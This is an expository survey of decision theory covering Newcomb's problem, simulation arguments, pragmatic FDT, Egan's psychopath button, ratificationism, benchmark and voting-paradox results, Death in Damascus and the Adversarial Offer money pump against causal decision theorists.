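Neal doubts that categories could support near-perfect forecasts, because a person's choice may depend on a stray memory or on a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation. To predict such choices with 99.99% accuracy, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room she is sitting in. No current technology comes close to this, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, though Neal leaves open whether an approximate one would be enough. He also assumes that consciousness depends only on how a system functions. On that assumption, the simulated person is conscious and can't tell that she isn't the real one.

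Neal and Aaronson both suggested in the 2000s that the possibility of being the simulation changes what the agent should do. Let c be the probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible in either case.

- If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. The real agent gets $1,000,000 more as a result, whether the real agent takes one box or two.
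- If she is the real agent, the contents of the box are already settled, and one-boxing costs her $1,000.

Causal reasoning therefore gives

one-boxing's lead = c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000.

With c = 1/2 this is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. One-boxing stays ahead as long as c is more than 1 in 1,001. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, because neither effect depends on what the other copy chooses. Neal calculates that under EDT the lead is $999,000 times the accuracy, about twice CDT's figure when the predictor is nearly perfect. Under EDT the agent's choice is also evidence of what the other copy chooses, while under CDT only the effects of this copy's choice count.

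The result holds only if the simulated agent cares about the real one. If she didn't, she would have nothing at stake as a simulation, so she should choose as if she were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and she is never sure which of them she is. He would also have her take both boxes if simulations weren't conscious, because she would then know she was real.

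One might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, in which the agent knows that the predictor has already acted. Neal replies that if the agent must know this, nobody can stage Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor. Either way, he concludes, CDT gives the right answer in every version that makes sense, and the intuition that one-boxing must be right when the predictor is 99.99% accurate does not support EDT. His causal reasoner collects the million because of what she believes about consciousness and about where she might be, so a follower of CDT without those beliefs still gets $1,000.

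### Whether causal reasoning can match the best policy

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) investigates how far this approach generalises. Its benchmark is the policy that is best in advance, the one with the highest expected payoff conditional on adopting it. This standard is evidential, so it avoids the timing problem in Gauthier's theory.

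The first example is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, and on heads it fills the box at random. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. One-boxing averages $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. Philosophers disagree about questions such as how confident the agent should be that she is the simulation. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it equally between the real agent and the simulation, so the simulation gets 1/4. "Thirders" give equal weight to the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails and the simulation after tails, so the simulation gets 1/3.

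By the formula above, one-boxing is better by $249,250 for a halfer and by about $332,667 for a thirder, so both take one box. Only the thirder's figure is consistent with the advantage calculated in advance, which is $499,000 ($750,000 minus $251,000). On average 1.5 copies face the choice, and 1.5 times $332,667 is about $499,000.

The general result rests on the same arithmetic. If the agent weights copies by their expected number, the causal effects of a slight change in her odds, added up over all the copies, equal the change in the payoff she could expect in advance. At the best policy no slight change raises that payoff, so an agent who expects to follow the policy has no better act by CDT's standard. Such a policy is called *ratifiable*. Cooper and colleagues show that, given thirder beliefs, the best policy is always ratifiable when the predictor in effect samples the agent's choice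 a fixed number of times and responds to the samples. They extend this to any predictor whose response varies smoothly with her odds by giving the agent more elaborate beliefs about where she might be.

Bad policies can be ratifiable too, as a game from Neal's paper shows. The predictor runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority. Every copy one-boxes with probability m, and a simulated copy affects the forecast only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2m(1 − m). Three of the four copies are simulations, so

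one-boxing's lead = (3/4) × 2m(1 − m) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000.

The lead is zero at m ≈ 0.99983, where the agent takes both boxes about once in 6,000 plays. This is also the best policy to choose in advance. On average, she gains 17 cents from the transparent box and loses 8 cents from the opaque one, for a total of $1,000,000.08. As the number of simulations grows, the majority vote gets closer to filling the opaque box whenever she is more likely than not to one-box, and the possible gain approaches $500.

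At m = 0, however, the lead is −$250. If all the other copies are going to two-box, one simulation that one-boxes cannot change the majority, so each copy does best by two-boxing as well. Constant two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, and it earns $1,000. Cooper and colleagues find something similar in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, where causal reasoning endorses defecting for certain, and also cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 or about 0.88. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is the best policy available, and about 0.36 is the worst. So a causal reasoner with suitable beliefs may follow the best policy, but her theory does not favor it over the others it endorses.

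Their results also have a limit. In some problems where the response jumps suddenly as the agent's odds change, no reasonable account of her beliefs about where she is makes CDT compatible with the best policy. The predictor who can be fooled has such a jump at m = 0.5. At m = 0.51, lowering m slightly would leave the box full, so an agent who considers only the effects of small changes has no reason to one-box and has reason to keep lowering m until it falls past 0.5.

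### Pragmatic FDT

Functional decision theory (FDT) reaches one-boxing without asking the agent to doubt that she is real. Under the simulation approach, she influences either the actual choice or the forecast, depending on which copy she is, whereas under FDT she chooses as if she were setting both. To apply FDT, she has to know whether the predictor is running the same procedure as she is, and critics argue that there is often no fact of the matter. Pragmatic FDT, a variant from mid-2026, avoids having to settle that question in general. The agent follows CDT by default and departs from it only when she finds a usable match between her own procedure and something in the world.

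A match here is an isomorphism, a way of relabelling inputs and outputs so that two procedures do the same thing. For example, a calculator that prints a minus sign wherever an ordinary one leaves it out, and leaves it out wherever the ordinary one prints it, matches the ordinary one once we swap the signs. The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends, and its expected utility.
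2. She looks for likely matches by ordinary means, such as comparing code, trying both procedures on many inputs, or testing a predictor in randomised trials.
3. For each match, she finds the policy that would do best if her choice also fixed the output of the matching process. She weights this by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT supposes.
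4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the act from step 1. If none does, she follows CDT.

In Newcomb's problem, let s be the probability that the predictor's process matches hers, and b the probability that the box is full if it doesn't. The expected payoffs are:

- One-boxing: s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × b × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − s) × b × $1,000,000.

The terms with b are the same, so she one-boxes if s is above 0.001. In this calculation, a real match counts against two-boxing as well as in favour of one-boxing. If she instead compares one-boxing with CDT's figure from step 1, which ignores the match, the threshold becomes 0.001/(1 − b). This is still about 0.001 for someone who expects an empty box, but it is 0.01 for someone who thinks the box is 90% likely to be full.

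Her verdict changes with the predictor. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor uses only nationality. Her choice can't change her nationality, so there is no match and she takes both boxes. She does the same if the predictor looks for a gene that is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing. This agrees with Neal's verdict on prediction by category. In the nationality case, a Scot who follows the advice leaves with $1,001,000.

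A perceptive human predictor responds to how the agent reasons, but only roughly. The agent would like to convey that she will one-box if the predictor is sharp enough to foresee it and two-box otherwise. Since this is hard to convey, she usually takes both boxes, and the predictor usually foresees it. Against a predictor who simulates her, she takes one box. But if she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes inside it and two-boxes outside, which again earns $1,001,000.

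Critics of FDT complain that its advice flips abruptly when a predictor becomes slightly more sophisticated. The pragmatic reply is that the advice should flip wherever a usable match appears or disappears. The perceptive human is an awkward case for this reply. A good judge of character surely has more than one chance in a thousand of tracking the agent's reasoning, and at those odds the agent should one-box under steps 3 and 4. She can avoid this by discarding the match at step 2 as possible but not likely. But then the decision depends on what she means by "likely", which the four steps don't define, and the figure of 0.001 is never used.

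With CDT as her default, she never does worse than a follower of CDT by her own estimates, but she can still do worse in fact. If she assigns a 1% probability to a match with the nationality predictor, and expects an empty box otherwise, she one-boxes and gives up $1,000 that a follower of CDT would have kept.

Accurate beliefs don't protect her either, because a predictor can reward her for taking her second choice. Suppose a left button pays $10, a right button pays $5, and the predictor adds $100 to whichever button her procedure ranks second. If she ranks left first, pressing right would pay $105, so it seems that right should come first. But if she ranks right first, the bonus moves to left, which would then pay $110. Whichever button she ranks first, she presses it and gets only $10 or $5. Falling back on CDT doesn't help, because a CDT agent also takes the option she ranks first. An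 agent who ranked the buttons and then tossed a coin to choose between them would collect the bonus half the time. A defender could call the game unfair because the predictor responds to how she ranks the buttons and not only to which one she presses, but that complaint would apply equally if she had never departed from CDT.

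## The psychopath button: choices that count as evidence against themselves

In the game that rewards an agent's second choice, ranking a button first makes it the worse one to press. The philosopher Andy Egan described a related problem that needs no predictor in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). Paul can press a button that would kill every psychopath. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is fairly confident that he isn't a psychopath, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

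Suppose refraining is worth 0 to Paul, and pressing is worth +10 if he survives and −100 if he dies.

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | −100 | +10 |
| Refrains | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that Paul now thinks he is 5% likely to be a psychopath. Pressing can't turn him into one, so CDT uses the 5%, values pressing at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = +4.5, and recommends it. Suppose also that pressing would be evidence that raises the probability to 90%. EDT then values pressing at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89 and recommends refraining.

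Egan thought that pressing the button was plainly irrational. Dohrn reports in *Egan and Agents* that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported Egan. Lewis had accused EDT of following an ostrich's policy by avoiding acts that bring bad news but do no harm. Dohrn turns the accusation against CDT, because by pressing, Paul would be ignoring news about what the button will do to him.

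Many people who share Egan's reaction also want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In both problems, the agent's choice is correlated with a fact she can't influence. But taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the prediction was, whereas pressing is better only if Paul is not a psychopath. Much of the work on Egan's case has been an attempt to use this difference to build a theory that rules out pressing but still supports taking both boxes.

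### Why Paul cannot settle on either option

CDT is indifferent between the options when the chance p that Paul is a psychopath satisfies 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 0, which gives p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. It recommends pressing if p is lower and refraining if p is higher. Paul's estimate of 5% is below the threshold, but it depends on what he expects to do. If pressing would put the probability at 90%, his chance of pressing can be at most 5/90, or about 5.6%, because a higher chance would put his overall probability of being a psychopath above 5%.

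Let x be the probability that he will press, and suppose that refraining would leave him 4% likely to be a psychopath. Then

probability that Paul is a psychopath = 0.04 + 0.86x,

CDT's value for pressing = 5.6 − 94.6x.

| Paul's probability of pressing | Probability that he is a psychopath | CDT's value for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | +5.6 |
| 1.2% | 5% | +4.5 |
| 5.9% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 12.6% | −3.9 |
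| 50% | 47% | −41.7 |
| 100% | 90% | −89 |

Once Paul decides to press the button because CDT recommends it, CDT recommends against pressing. If he then becomes sure that he will refrain, it recommends pressing again. Philosophers call this *decision instability*, and it can cost an agent money if a predictor bets against her. Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable, meaning that neither still looks best by causal reasoning once he is sure of choosing it. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing is ratifiable because CDT values it at $1,000 more than one-boxing, however sure the agent is of her choice.

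### Noonan's argument that two-boxers must press

Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, argues that nobody can consistently take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuse to press the psychopath button. He uses another of Egan's cases, Newcomb's Firebomb. An opaque box always holds $1,000,000 and a firebomb. The agent can open only that box, or also open a transparent box containing $1,000. If an almost infallible predictor has forecast that she will open the transparent box, it has wired that box so that opening it burns the million. Opening both boxes will therefore almost certainly leave her with only $1,000, and Noonan agrees with Egan that she should not do it.

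He gets there from uncontroversial cases in four steps:

1. There is no predictor, and the transparent box holds $900. The agent gives less than one chance in 200 million to its being wired to the bomb. Everyone agrees that she should open both boxes.
2. She must open the opaque box together with one of two transparent boxes, which hold $900 and $1,000. The predictor has wired both transparent boxes if it forecast that she would open the $1,000 one, and otherwise neither. Opening the $1,000 box gains her $100 more whether or not the boxes are wired, so a two-boxer should open it, for the same reason that she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
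3. The same boxes are available, and she may now open the opaque box alone as well. Noonan carries over both earlier verdicts. The $900 box is better than no transparent box, and the $1,000 box is better than the $900 box.
4. The $900 box disappears, which leaves Newcomb's Firebomb. Removing an inferior option should not make a rational option irrational, so opening the $1,000 box must still be rational.

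Noonan reaches the psychopath button by the same steps, with a Blue Button in place of the $900 box. The Blue Button also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee, and psychopaths are no more likely than anyone else to press it. Noonan takes this form of argument from Ahmed but draws the opposite conclusion. *Smokers and psychos* (Ahmed 2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Ahmed and Noonan agree that a two-boxer has to press, but Noonan infers that two-boxing was wrong in the first place.

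The third step is the weakest. These are the payoffs when all three options are available:

| | Boxes wired | Boxes not wired |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Opaque box and $900 box | $900 | $1,000,900 |
| Opaque box and $1,000 box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Let w be the agent's overall probability that the boxes are wired. By causal reasoning, adding the $900 box to the opaque box is worthwhile only if w is below 0.0009, and adding the $1,000 box only if w is below 0.001. In the first step w was tiny, but in the third it depends on how likely she thinks she is to open the $1,000 box. If she thinks that probability is above about 0.09%, CDT ranks taking the opaque box alone above adding the $900 box, so the verdict from the first step no longer applies.

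Noonan anticipates this and replies in a note that she can still use the argument for the $900 box, because the boxes are very unlikely to be wired *given* that she opens it. But a causal theorist doesn't evaluate an act by that kind of conditional probability, so the reply won't persuade her.

The argument does bear on someone who compares two options by asking how things would look after choosing each. She prefers the $900 box to the opaque box alone, the $1,000 box to the $900 box, and the opaque box alone to the $1,000 box, so her preferences are circular. To refuse the $1,000 box in the Firebomb and still two-box in Newcomb's problem, she must either accept circular preferences or let the presence of the $900 box affect how she ranks the other two options. Noonan has shown that the combination requires one of these concessions, but not that it is incoherent.

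Noonan's case against opening the $1,000 box also helps his opponents. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say in advance that she will get more than she would by one-boxing, whatever the box holds. Nobody can say this in the Firebomb, so Noonan concludes that the only reason for two-boxing is missing there. A two-boxer can accept this as her reason for choosing differently in the two problems. Noonan tentatively suggests that the aim of getting more than one *would have* got justifies a choice only if it yields an aim about what will actually happen. That would undermine two-boxing directly, but a causal theorist thinks that choosing well simply involves comparing an act with what its alternative would have brought about.

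### Preferring ratifiable options

Egan considered a repair called lexical ratificationism. The agent prefers any ratifiable option to any option that isn't ratifiable, and otherwise follows EDT. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the agent takes both boxes. Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable, so he follows EDT and doesn't press the button.

The rule gives both verdicts Egan wanted, but he rejected it because a poor option can be ratifiable when much better ones are not. Suppose an agent may open a black door, open a white door or take an envelope containing $5. If the predictor forecasts a door, it puts $100 behind that door and $110 behind the other. If it forecasts the envelope, it leaves both doors empty. It is right 99% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to have forecast either of the other two options.

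Opening either door brings about $100 on average. But once the agent is sure of opening one door, the other looks about $10 better, so neither door is ratifiable. If she is sure of taking the envelope, each door is worth only about $1, so the envelope is ratifiable. Under lexical ratificationism, she should therefore take $5 and leave $100, because the rule ignores how small the $10 regret is compared with the loss from taking the envelope.

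### Deliberating until the advice stops changing

Other theories keep CDT's formula but change the point in deliberation at which the agent acts on its result. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent's inclinations and beliefs adjust to each other, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce used models of this kind to answer Egan. Paul first calculates that pressing is worth +4.5. That makes him more inclined to press, which is evidence that he is a psychopath, so he calculates again. He is ready to choose only when another calculation would not change his inclination. Joyce argues that Paul should wait because his inclinations are freely available evidence about what the button would do, and he should use all such evidence before he acts.

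In Newcomb's problem, each recalculation favours two-boxing, so the agent becomes sure she will take both boxes. Paul instead ends up at x = 5.9%, where the chance that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and both options are worth 0. On Arntzenius's version, this state of partial inclination is the rational outcome. On Joyce's, Paul may pick either act once he reaches it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT in much the same way. Ahmed had claimed that standard CDT recommends pressing the button. Schwarz answers that CDT doesn't imply a rational agent would decide to press it, and that she should instead become undecided and unsure whether she is a psychopath.

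But Paul eventually has to press or refrain, and this theory doesn't rule out pressing. If many people like Paul ended up in this state and 5.9% of them pressed, those who pressed would average −89 and the whole group about −5.3. People who always refrained would get 0. This gap doesn't show up in the causal values, which are 0 for both options, because they are calculated using the same probability of being a psychopath whether or not a person presses. Anyone who agrees with Egan that pressing is irrational will want a theory that rules it out.

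The stopping point can also depend on where the agent starts. In the game with the doors and the envelope, an agent who begins by expecting to take the envelope never gets a reason to change her mind. One who begins divided between the doors can remain evenly divided, and then values each door at about $104. Skyrms's process lets her stop at either point. Schwarz prefers to accept only the best of these states by some measure of goodness, which would rule out the envelope but requires a second standard besides CDT's own. (Learning agents who play the same game repeatedly need a resting point too.)

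### Comparing an act with its alternatives

Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory gives each act credit for how well it does relative to the other options in the same state. In every state the theory sets a benchmark, which can be the average payoff of the available options. An act's score is then

score of A = Σ P(K | A) × (U(A and K) − benchmark in K), summed over the hypotheses K.

It uses EDT's conditional probabilities, so Paul considers what pressing the button would reveal about him. Because it subtracts the benchmark, an act isn't rated higher just for being evidence that the world is a good one.

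The benchmark is the average payoff of Paul's two options, which is −50 if he is a psychopath and +5 if he isn't. Measured against it, pressing scores 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5 and refraining scores 0.04 × 50 + 0.96 × (−5) = −2.8, so he refrains. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $500 above the benchmark in both states and one-boxing is $500 below it, so the agent takes both boxes.

A worthless third option upsets this result. Let the agent in Newcomb's problem also have the option of walking away with nothing. The benchmark falls to $667,000 when the box is full and to about $333 when it is empty, with these consequences:

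| | Above the benchmark if B is full | Above the benchmark if B is empty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $333,000 | −$333 | $329,667 |
| Both boxes | $334,000 | $667 | $4,000 |

Benchmark theory now recommends one-boxing, because every act except walking away scores very well when the box is full, and one-boxing is the act that makes a full box likely. Wedgwood can reply that only options worth considering should affect the benchmark, which would exclude walking away. But the theory still recommends one-boxing if the third option is instead a bet that pays $2,000 if the box is empty and nothing if it is full. This bet is harder to dismiss because no other option beats it in every state.

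Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) gives a reason to want a theory of this sort. An act can bring the good news that the world is already good, or that the act itself can make the world better. Gallow argues that an agent should ignore the first kind of news and act on the second. When there are only two options, the agent scores each by Chloe's measure of wealth created, which is how much more it brings than the other would have. The agent therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. For Paul, pressing scores −89 and refraining scores −5.6, so he refrains.

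These figures are exactly twice the benchmark scores. Gallow's rule also favors an envelope that averages $10 over one that averages $20, a drawback that Chloe accepted. It gives the same answer as Egan about the button, but it does not always favor the option that earns more on average.

With more than two options, a theory of this kind has to combine many pairwise comparisons, which Abelard Podgorski's tournament theory treats as matches between the options. The three-option case in Noonan's argument is a problem for any such theory because every option loses a match. Opening the $900 box beats opening the opaque box alone by $900, and the $1,000 box beats the $900 box by $100. But the opaque box alone beats the $1,000 box, because someone who opens the $1,000 box would almost certainly have been $999,000 better off with the opaque box alone, while someone who opens the opaque box alone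 misses only $1,000. Whichever option the theory selects, one of the other two beats it.

### Briggs's voting result

Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, argues that such failures are no accident. An agent choosing between acts can think of herself as having several possible future selves, one for each act. The selves share her desires but differ in their evidence, because each knows which act she performed. A decision theory then works like a voting rule that combines their opinions. Briggs proposes two conditions on the rule:

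- The *Pareto* condition: if every future self prefers one act to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- *Self-sovereignty*: when the rule ranks two acts against each other, only the opinions of the selves who would perform those two acts count.

No rule that ranks the acts in a consistent order can satisfy both conditions in every problem. A game with three doors, A, B and C, arranged in a circle, shows why. A very accurate predictor puts $100 behind the door it expects the agent to open, $200 behind the next door round the circle, and nothing behind the third.

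| The self who opened | Likes best | Likes next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Under self-sovereignty, only the opinions of the selves who opened A and B count in ranking A against B, and both prefer B. The third self disagrees, but her opinion can't count, so the ranking must be the same as if she had agreed. All three would then prefer B, and the Pareto condition would rank B above A. The same reasoning puts C above B and A above C, so the ranking is circular, as majority rankings of three candidates can be. Knowing how strongly each self prefers one door to another wouldn't help, because the argument uses only the direction of the preferences.

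Each theory violates one of the conditions. EDT values an act by the opinion of the self who performs it, so it satisfies self-sovereignty. It violates the Pareto condition in Newcomb's problem, where both selves would rather have taken both boxes. CDT averages the opinions of all the selves, weighting each by how likely the agent is to become that self. Paul's initial +4.5 is such an average, combining 1.2% of the −89 from the self who presses with 98.8% of the +5.6 from the self who refrains. CDT satisfies the Pareto condition, but when there are three acts, its ranking of two of them can depend on the opinion of the self who performs the third. Benchmark theory scores each act by the opinion of the self who performs it. It violates the Pareto condition when the agent can also walk away from the boxes, because it recommends taking one box even though all three selves would prefer two boxes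 to one.

The result is only as compelling as its two conditions, and self-sovereignty is the easier one to question. Paul might reasonably care what he would think after some third act, if he has a good chance of performing it. He might also regard his present beliefs as the right ones to act on, and see no reason to give any weight to what his future selves would think. The Pareto condition has more appeal, but it is the condition one-boxers reject.

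Briggs thinks that most decisions don't raise the conflict, because all the agent's future selves have the same preferences, so every plausible rule agrees. This happens, for example, if the agent already knows from introspection whatever she would have learned from her act. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that proper deliberation can break the correlation between act and state even in Newcomb's problem, so that EDT agrees with CDT. Something similar could happen to Paul. If he knows that he is pressing because of a calculation, and that psychopaths are no more likely than others to calculate in this way, he learns nothing new from pressing. Egan's case has to stipulate that pressing is still evidence of psychopathy after Paul has reasoned about it.

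### Keeping CDT as it was, or repairing EDT

Some causal theorists don't think the button calls for a new theory. Williamson, in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), defends CDT against the button and against the many revisions it has prompted. One reason to doubt the intuition that Paul shouldn't press is that readers may imagine him with his finger already on the button. By then he should think he is probably a psychopath, and CDT also recommends stopping. CDT recommends pressing only while he is confident that he won't press.

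Readers may also give death a lower value than the example does. With a 5% chance of being a psychopath, CDT recommends refraining if death is worse than −190, and someone who is horrified by the button might just value death that low. This can't fully explain the objection to pressing, because many people would still object if we made psychopathy unlikely enough, or the benefit of pressing large enough, for CDT to recommend pressing again.

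Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that a version of CDT that allows for risk aversion could make the case less troubling for the theory. In Lara Buchak's model, an agent values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding the possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. If Paul squares the probability, pressing is worth −100 + 0.95² × 110 = −0.7, so he refrains. An agent who weighs risk this way still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing dominates.

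But this explanation does not use the evidence that pressing provides. If it were right, Paul would also turn down an ordinary lottery with the same odds and prizes, where his choice reveals nothing about him. And if his initial chance of being a psychopath were 4% instead of 5%, pressing would be worth +1.4 and he would press, even if pressing still raised the chance to 90%. Solomon's approach may show that some people who refrain are not counterexamples to CDT, but it gives a risk-neutral person no reason to refrain.

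Dohrn repairs EDT instead. An agent using EDT imagines performing each act and treats it as evidence. If the fact it bears on is already settled, one of these imagined acts will mislead her. When box B is full, for instance, imagining that she takes both boxes wrongly suggests that it is empty. Dohrn asks her to suppose that the fact is settled one way, then the other, and check whether EDT's choice still seems reasonable. One-boxing fails this test because it yields $1,000 less than taking both boxes on either supposition. She should then replace her conditional probabilities with fictional ones that are the same for every act. With these, she takes both boxes, as CDT recommends.

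This works for the button only if the test doesn't override EDT there. If Paul used the same fictional probability c of being a psychopath for both acts, pressing would be worth 10 − 110c, and he would press whenever c was below 1/11. But the test seems to distinguish the two cases. Refraining is the right choice if Paul is a psychopath, so he can't tell in advance that EDT's advice is a mistake. He can therefore keep his ordinary conditional probabilities, and he refrains.

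A small fine in Newcomb's problem makes this distinction look fragile. Suppose anyone who takes both boxes and finds B empty must pay $1,001. One-boxing is then $1 better when B is empty, though still $1,000 worse when it is full. If the test rules out only choices that are worse on every supposition, it no longer rules out one-boxing. The agent then returns to ordinary EDT, which puts one-boxing almost $980,000 ahead. With a fine of $999, she would still take both boxes. Gallow's rule also switches to one-boxing, but only when the fine exceeds $2,000. At exactly $2,000, it ranks the two options equally.

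## The Adversarial Offer: losing money to a predictor who bets against you

Paul could safely leave the button alone, but neither option is safe in an older problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will survive only if Death is in the other city. Death chose his city yesterday, after predicting where the man would go, and cannot change it.

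In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) suppose that the man values his life at $1,000, that fleeing costs $1, and that Death's forecasts are always right.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flees to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

If the man is 90% sure that he will stay, he thinks Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as he becomes more inclined to flee, he must think it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, and staying begins to look better. He stops deliberating when he is 50.05% likely to stay and both options are worth $499.50. Soares and Levinstein assume that something like a mental coin toss then decides for him, and that Death can foresee the result. So the man dies either way, and nearly half the time he also pays $1 to flee to Aleppo. Under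 EDT and FDT, he stays and saves the dollar. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a causal reasoner in this position behaves as though Death could foresee everything he does except his final decision.

More careful deliberation does not make EDT and CDT agree here, although Huttegger argued that it could in Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) extends his model to a version of this story with unequal payoffs, where the agreement breaks down. Restoring agreement would require specifying how strongly the agent's inclinations shift compared with how strongly the correlation between act and state fades.

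Nobody profits from the dollar the man wastes on travel. *Death in Damascus*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, adds a seller who does profit, by offering the man a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. A causal reasoner who doesn't revise his beliefs while choosing thinks at least one city gives him an even or better chance of survival, so he values the ticket at $5.50 or more and buys it. Once he has chosen a city, he expects to find Death there. The ticket now seems worthless to him, so he will sell it back for a cent, leaving the seller with a profit of 99 cents.

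### Two boxes at a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, get a similar result from a single purchase, which they call the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers a buyer two closed boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. Both believe his predictions are right 75% of the time. For now, we assume she has no way to randomize her choice that he can't predict.

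| The seller expected her to buy | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| Neither | $3 | $3 |

The box she buys is full only if the forecast was wrong, so on average she makes 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

A follower of CDT uses the probabilities she had before choosing. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ her probability that he expected her to buy neither. Then

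probability that box 1 is full = p₀ + p₂,

probability that box 2 is full = p₀ + p₁.

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to her, so she expects a profit of at least $0.50 from buying it. She can't avoid this by changing her mind about the forecast. If she expects to buy box 1, and therefore thinks it is 75% likely to be empty, then box 2 is at least 75% likely to be full, and buying it for $1 seems profitable.

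Once she has paid, her purchase is evidence of what the seller predicted, so she now agrees with him that her box is only 25% likely to be full and is worth 75 cents. A follower of EDT considers this evidence before paying and keeps her dollar. FDT and the other one-boxing theories also seem to recommend declining.

The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If he is right with probability 1/2 + ε, he can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes he fills. If he is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10, the buyer expects one of the boxes to earn her at least 5 cents, but she loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable even when being predictable makes them lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, a game with much the same structure. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds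 against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

### Why a voluntary loss is worse than a missed prize

Followers of CDT also do badly in Newcomb's problem, but they don't lose money there. They leave with $1,000, and because they expect box B to be empty, they wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. In the Adversarial Offer, they give up money they could have kept, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a much more serious fault. A predictor can deny a prize to any theory's followers by reserving it for a rival's, but such prizes give no general way to make people pay when they are free to leave.

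Lewis's defence of two-boxing doesn't work here either. Two-boxers can say that they never had a chance to get the million, but a buyer could have avoided her average loss of 25 cents, because declining pays exactly $0 whatever the seller predicted. A causal theorist might answer that people who decline are also choosing badly. The seller usually predicts that they will decline and fills both boxes, so buying either box would have earned them an average profit of $1.625 (if his mistaken predictions are split evenly between the boxes). That may be a reason to regret declining, but it doesn't help buyers, because only the people who decline could have made this average profit.

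Staging Newcomb's problem costs the predictor a million dollars for every one-boxer it recognises, so a causal theorist can reasonably expect never to face it and dismiss her poor result there. But anyone who can predict her choices slightly better than chance would profit from making her the Adversarial Offer, and so has a reason to seek her out. She could still insist that CDT was never meant for such cases, and that judging it by them is like testing how a car performs underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that many decision theorists will want to say this, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which those theorists use to show what is attractive about CDT.

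### Paying to avoid the offer

An average loss leaves some room for argument, because EDT and CDT disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes his forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays him $0.20. She can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

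She knows, however, that she follows CDT and will therefore buy one of the boxes. From Monday's point of view, that purchase is just another future event, and she forecasts its result as an outsider would:

- If she refuses to pay, she expects 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.
- If she pays, she gets −$0.20.

So she pays and is certain to lose 20 cents, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call this a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that the agent finds acceptable as each is offered but that together guarantee a loss. Some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility assume that a rational agent would never accept a Dutch book.

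The loss doesn't depend on her following CDT on Monday. She would also pay if she followed EDT that day but knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday, because the problem is the purchase she would make on Tuesday.

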